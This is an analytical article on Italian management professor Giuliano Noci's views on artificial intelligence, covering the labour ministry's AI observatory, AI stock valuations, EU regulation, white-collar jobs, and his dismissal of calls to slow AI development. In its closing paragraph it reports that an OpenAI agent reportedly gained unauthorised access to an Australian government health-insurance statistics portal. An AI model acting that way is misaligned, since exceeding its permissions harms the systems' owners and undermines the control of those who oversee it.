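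The labour ministry set up the observatory by decree on 15 December 2025 (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025). Its job is to write a strategy for AI at work, monitor the effects on employment and identify the industries that AI changes most. The decree mentions the replacement of workers by AI systems. Two days later, after a public consultation, the ministry adopted its first guidelines on AI at work (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025).

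The labour minister, Marina Calderone, wants the observatory's data to help update collective agreements and publicly funded training. Under the decree, the labour minister is president of the observatory and Benanti chairs the ethics commission, according to Certifico, although Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (2026) reported that Benanti would lead the observatory.

The Politecnico's biography describes Noci as a member of the observatory's "Technical-Scientific Committee", but the observatory has four. Ministero del Lavoro's *D.M. N.51/2026* (2026) lists him among the eight members of the one that monitors the labour market, an unpaid three-year post. Teti, who was on the first strategy committee, is also a member. The committee studies productivity, jobs, skills and training needs, and identifies the occupations most exposed to AI. It must report at least every six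 months to a steering committee of ministry and regional representatives and outside experts. If the results are unsatisfactory, the steering committee can set quarterly goals, and members who miss them risk losing their seats, while the strategy committee faces no comparable check.

On 5 November 2026 the observatory held a working session in Rome on a national strategy for AI and work (Italpress' *IA e lavoro, l'Osservatorio verso una Strategia nazionale* (2026)). The preliminary results of its research plan were to help set the priorities, according to TG Toscana's *IA e lavoro* (2026). A month later the strategy for 2027–2029 and updated guidelines were approved at a steering committee meeting (Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026)). This strategy covers only work and is separate from the national one that Butti's committee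 is updating. A different technical committee was responsible for drafting the work strategy, so Noci most likely contributed to the evidence on jobs and skills.

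## What Noci says about artificial intelligence

Noci comments on AI mainly in columns for *Il Sole 24 Ore* and in interviews with other Italian newspapers and news sites. AI was a regular subject for him by 2025, when he wrote a book chapter about it and a column that contains most of his later themes. In 2026 he discussed it in at least two more columns and three interviews. The columns are short, rely heavily on metaphor and give figures without sources.

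### The American bubble

Noci (2025) argued in *Se l’innovazione in Europa soffoca tra i regolamenti* that AI has produced two bubbles. One is a financial bubble, in which American companies' share prices and spending exceed what their future profits can justify. The other is a European bubble of regulation.

For the American bubble he gave these figures:

- Shares in the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia) cost more than 40 times the companies' earnings, which he described as the level that burst the internet bubble around 2000.
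- Since 2024 Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla had invested $560 billion in AI and earned $35 billion from it.
- OpenAI was worth $300 billion on estimated revenue of $13 billion, and Anthropic $183 billion on $2–4 billion.

He also objected to circular deals, such as one in which OpenAI was buying $100 billion of chips from AMD and getting a stake in AMD in return.

The second comparison works out at $16 invested for every dollar earned, which makes the companies' position look worse than it was. A data centre built in 2025 earns money for years, and most had only just opened or were still under construction. Some of the gains, such as better advertising on Meta's platforms, probably do not count as AI revenue. But Noci also cited estimates that the companies would need an extra $2 trillion a year by 2030 to cover the cost of their data centres, and $35 billion is very little by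 comparison.

The figures for Anthropic are easier to check, because the company has since gone public. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November 2026. By 4 December its shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The table multiplies quarterly revenue by four to get a yearly rate.

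| | Value | Yearly revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noci's figures, October 2025 | $183 billion | $2–4 billion | 46–92 |
| Same value, actual revenue | $183 billion | $5.6 billion | 33 |
| First day of trading | $1,750 billion | $68 billion | 26 |
| 4 December 2026 | about $2,170 billion | $68 billion | 32 |

Noci's estimate of Anthropic's revenue was too low for a company growing so fast, which made the shares look more expensive than they were. Revenue then grew twelvefold in a year, so his doubt that the money would arrive now looks wrong in this case. But the shares are about as expensive relative to revenue as they were when he wrote, and the price still reflects an expectation of years of rapid growth. Revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, when Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The company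 has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the current rate.

Economists at the Catholic University's observatory on public accounts reached a milder verdict on the market as a whole. *Intelligenza artificiale e valutazioni di borsa* (Galli, Martino and colleagues, 2026) found no general bubble in American shares. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, cost 27.3 times the past year's earnings, compared with 30 in the dot-com bubble. It cost 21.3 times forecast earnings, compared with 29 or 30 then. Noci's figure of 40 covers only seven companies, and the economists agree that the high prices are concentrated in a few technology firms. Many of these firms are very profitable, unlike the typical dot-com company.

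Their evidence on spending supports Noci. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested between 12% and 18% of their revenue from 2021 to 2024 and 32% in 2025. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, expects 48% in 2026. The five companies' new borrowing rose from under $20 billion in 2024 to about $105 billion in 2025. Galli and colleagues also report that the International Monetary Fund shares the concern about circular deals. When a technology company invests in an AI developer that then buys its chips or computing, the investment comes back as sales, and outsiders struggle to tell which sales the company funded itself. The Fund nevertheless considers the risk to financial stability contained for now.

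A Goldman Sachs estimate best shows how much optimism the prices contain. AI companies had gained about $27 trillion in market value since November 2022, while the bank valued the extra profits from AI at about $9 trillion in its basic estimate. Only more optimistic assumptions about how fast and how long profits will grow can close that gap.

Noci went further in *Noci (PoliMi): "Troppa euforia sull'IA, ora i mercati non ci credono più"*, an interview in La Repubblica of 27 June 2026. He said that there had been too much euphoria about AI, that the markets no longer believed in it, and that the giants would fail to keep their commitments. His claim about the markets was premature, since the Bank of England found that the valuations of AI companies rose faster than general share indices in the second quarter of 2026.

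In November, the Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies are listed, lost 10% in the week of Anthropic's flotation, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. A leadership crisis at Nvidia deepened the fall. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interprets the drop as a reaction to how companies pay for AI, since interest rates were high and most of the large American cloud companies were spending more cash than their operations brought in. This interpretation is close to Noci's worry about finance. But investors had hardly lost confidence in AI, since they bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares that same week.

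### Whether rules held Europe back

Noci considered the European bubble the more serious of the two. In the October column he wrote that regulation had prevented Europe from producing its own Big Tech and now threatened to stifle AI applications too. He complained that Americans build engines while Europeans write the highway code, and he mocked the AI Act and the EU's data strategy.

The claim about Big Tech does not fit the dates. Microsoft was founded in 1975, Amazon in 1994, Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied only since 2018, and the Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act, Data Act and AI Act came later. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence /2* links most of the EU's digital legislation to the first von der Leyen Commission, which took office in December 2019. By then the American companies already dominated the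 European market. Older laws, such as national rules on employment and bankruptcy, may have played a part, but Noci does not discuss them.

Finance explains more of Europe's lag than regulation does. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. A start-up in Italy also faces a European market divided by language and national law, while an American one can immediately sell to more than 300 million people. Draghi criticised digital regulation too, which supports Noci's view that it does harm, but not his view that it is the main cause.

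His claim about new applications is better supported. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones entered. Some of the lost apps may have been useless or intrusive, but with losses that large, some were probably good products.

There is less evidence on the AI Act itself. A January 2024 opinion article in Eunews warned that compliance costs could keep small firms from adopting AI, especially in Italy, but added that managing these costs well could help European technology companies grow. When Noci wrote his column, the obligations for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026, so the rules could not yet have had their full effect, though companies may have held back in anticipation. The national strategy that Noci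 helped to write is more measured than the column, since it treats the cost of complying with the AI Act as one obstacle among several.

### Work, inequality and power

Seven months later, Noci called for more political control over AI in *Il punto non è fermare la tecnologia ma governarla* (2026), a response to Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wrote that stopping AI would be as clever as banning electricity because someone might get a shock, and that what matters is who decides the direction of the technology. He described AI as an environment that people live in, because it filters information, steers what they buy and shapes opinion. He also warned that technology companies were reducing ethics to public relations.

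He named three areas of conflict. The first was work, where he expected AI to hit mid-level office workers, such as analysts, consultants, clerks, editors and programmers who do standard tasks. He thought manual jobs would survive, contrary to what some in Silicon Valley had predicted. Jobs that consist of repeating average mental tasks would disappear, though work as such would not.

American employment data for 2026 fit this quite well. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, while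 building data centres has raised construction employment to 319,000 jobs above trend.

It is less clear that AI is the cause. The decline began only months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganised their offices around AI. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic could explain part of it. Companies attributed only 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, although this count excludes people they never hired, who account for most of the gap. None of these figures covers Italy, where Noci now sits on the labour ministry committee meant to collect such evidence.

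The second area is inequality. Noci expected higher productivity, better wages and more free time if the gains from automation spread. If they stay with the owners of cloud computing, chips, data and models, he foresaw "digital petro-states" with large incomes from what they own but little social cohesion. The third area is power, because whoever controls the models and the interfaces influences how millions of people understand the world. Both arguments are conditional and harder to test than the one about jobs, but the mechanism is plausible, since very few companies can afford to train the most capable models and their customers depend on them.

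### Can both columns be right?

The May column is hard to reconcile with the October column's attack on rules. The GDPR and the EU's laws on digital services and markets address problems such as profiling, addictive design and the market power of platforms. The AI Act, which Noci mocked, bans certain manipulative systems. The electricity comparison also weakens the October column's argument, since governments let people use electricity under detailed rules on wiring, appliances, safety and often prices.

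Noci partly reconciled the two positions in June, in *Sovranità digitale e sfida dell’Europa* (Noci, 2026). He accepted that someone had to bring order to AI's "Far West" but insisted that this was not enough while the United States and China were building empires. On this view, Europe needs rules, but they give it little control over technology it does not make. Il Sole 24 Ore drew a similar lesson from a European Parliament research paper, concluding that rights need binding law but that regulation does not survive without adequate policies and infrastructure.

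This is a coherent position, and it matches the national strategy's aim of building some AI systems in Italy. It is also more moderate than the October column, where regulation appears almost entirely as a cause of decline. In these columns, Noci does not say which European rules he would keep, or whether he would weaken the AI Act, enforce it or add to it. In May he called for AI to be "humanised politically", but the only concrete measure he proposed was to train people to think better with the help of machines. That would do little about the concentration of ownership that worried him.

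### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down so that governments and companies could control it better. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to Italian press reports. Amodei's stated reason was his fear that AI could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to BFM.ru's *Акции ИИ-компаний падают на фоне призывов затормозить развитие нейросетей* (2026). He repeated the call at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, and Anthropic committed itself to independent evaluators, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

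Noci did not believe the explanation. In InsideOver's *"Il vero motivo non è etico", sul freno all'Ia parla Giuliano Noci*, an interview of 19 September, he attributed the change of heart to "extremely fragile" share valuations. A day later, in remarks to the newspaper site Quotidiano.net reproduced in Zazoom's *Il docente* (2026), he called the American executives a gang of *pataccari*, or peddlers of fakes. He argued that they had raised expectations they could not meet in the short term and were now backing down to save face. He also called the appeal a classic way to raise barriers to entry and preserve their lead.

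A company might want a slowdown to save face after promising too much, or to freeze a lead worth protecting. Both motives could apply to the same company, since an agreed slowdown would let every company cut spending without losing its place and would make it harder for newcomers to compete.

Some evidence supports a financial motive. The laboratories depend on outside money and have promised to spend far more than they earn. Outside evaluation and other safety requirements also cost a large company proportionally less than a small one. Others shared Noci's suspicion. Experts interviewed by BFM.ru saw the warnings as an attempt to ease competition and protect financial results. In Italy, Lorenzo Maternini argued in Giornale di Brescia's *AI, se l’etica diventa un abito utile a camuffare il profitto* that no manufacturer would turn its factory errors into an advertising campaign, as AI companies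 do. In *Tra sicurezza e marketing, cosa c’è dietro gli appelli al rallentamento*, the journalist Rachele Galli (2026) asked whether safety or marketing lay behind the appeals for a slowdown.

The timing counts against Noci's explanation. AI shares fell after the appeal, when Anthropic was two months away from selling its own shares to the public. A company trying to prop up a fragile valuation would not normally choose that moment to warn investors about its product. The concern was also not new, since Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, so it did not appear to need an excuse for poor results. The accusation that it was trying to preserve its lead is more plausible, because a company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit it.

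The other side also has a financial interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered Amodei by urging the industry to run as fast as it can, and Nvidia sells the chips the industry needs to do so. Even if Noci is right about the motive, that would not show whether the danger is real.

According to the headline of the Quotidiano.net interview, Noci thinks AI is not out of control but that public authorities must govern it. Amodei also wanted more control over how AI develops, but the two disagree about whether development has to slow down first, and Noci does not trust the companies to set the rules.

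### Transformation and loss of control

Noci has been calm about the technology itself since at least his 2025 book *Disordine* ("disorder"), subtitled *Le nuove coordinate del mondo*. The title of the fifth chapter is a question about whether AI will save or destroy us, and Noci's answer is that we can relax because it will only transform us. In the preface, the journalist Ferruccio de Bortoli writes that Noci advises readers to look for a synthesis where others see a conflict, including the one between human and artificial intelligence, and that human intelligence will not be overwhelmed if it rises to the challenge.

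De Bortoli supports this with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. De Bortoli takes it to mean that nothing can beat the emotional intelligence of a child who looks at the world with wonder, and adds that reproducing emotions might take infinite energy. It is unclear whether this argument is Noci's or de Bortoli's own. Moravec observed that computers in the 1980s could play board games well but had great difficulty with perception and movement, which come easily to a small child. He was describing what engineers found difficult at the time, not a permanent limit on machines.

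In the May column, Noci made the related argument that AI imitates some mental functions but has no consciousness, moral responsibility or desire. He concluded that people must keep making the judgements and answering for the consequences. His argument is less reassuring about safety, because a system can do harm while carrying out a task even if it has no desires.

Noci rarely discusses whether AI could escape human control. In his October and May columns he does not mention it, and the dangers he describes come from investors, regulators and the companies that own the technology. In the Quotidiano.net interview he denies that AI is out of control. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that one of its models might have tried to get into several Australian government websites. Hardware Upgrade, an Italian technology site, reported that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government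 portal for health insurance statistics on 18 June. One intrusion does not mean that people have lost control of AI in general. But while public ownership or better-distributed profits would answer Noci's worries about power, they would not by themselves stop an agent from exceeding its permissions.
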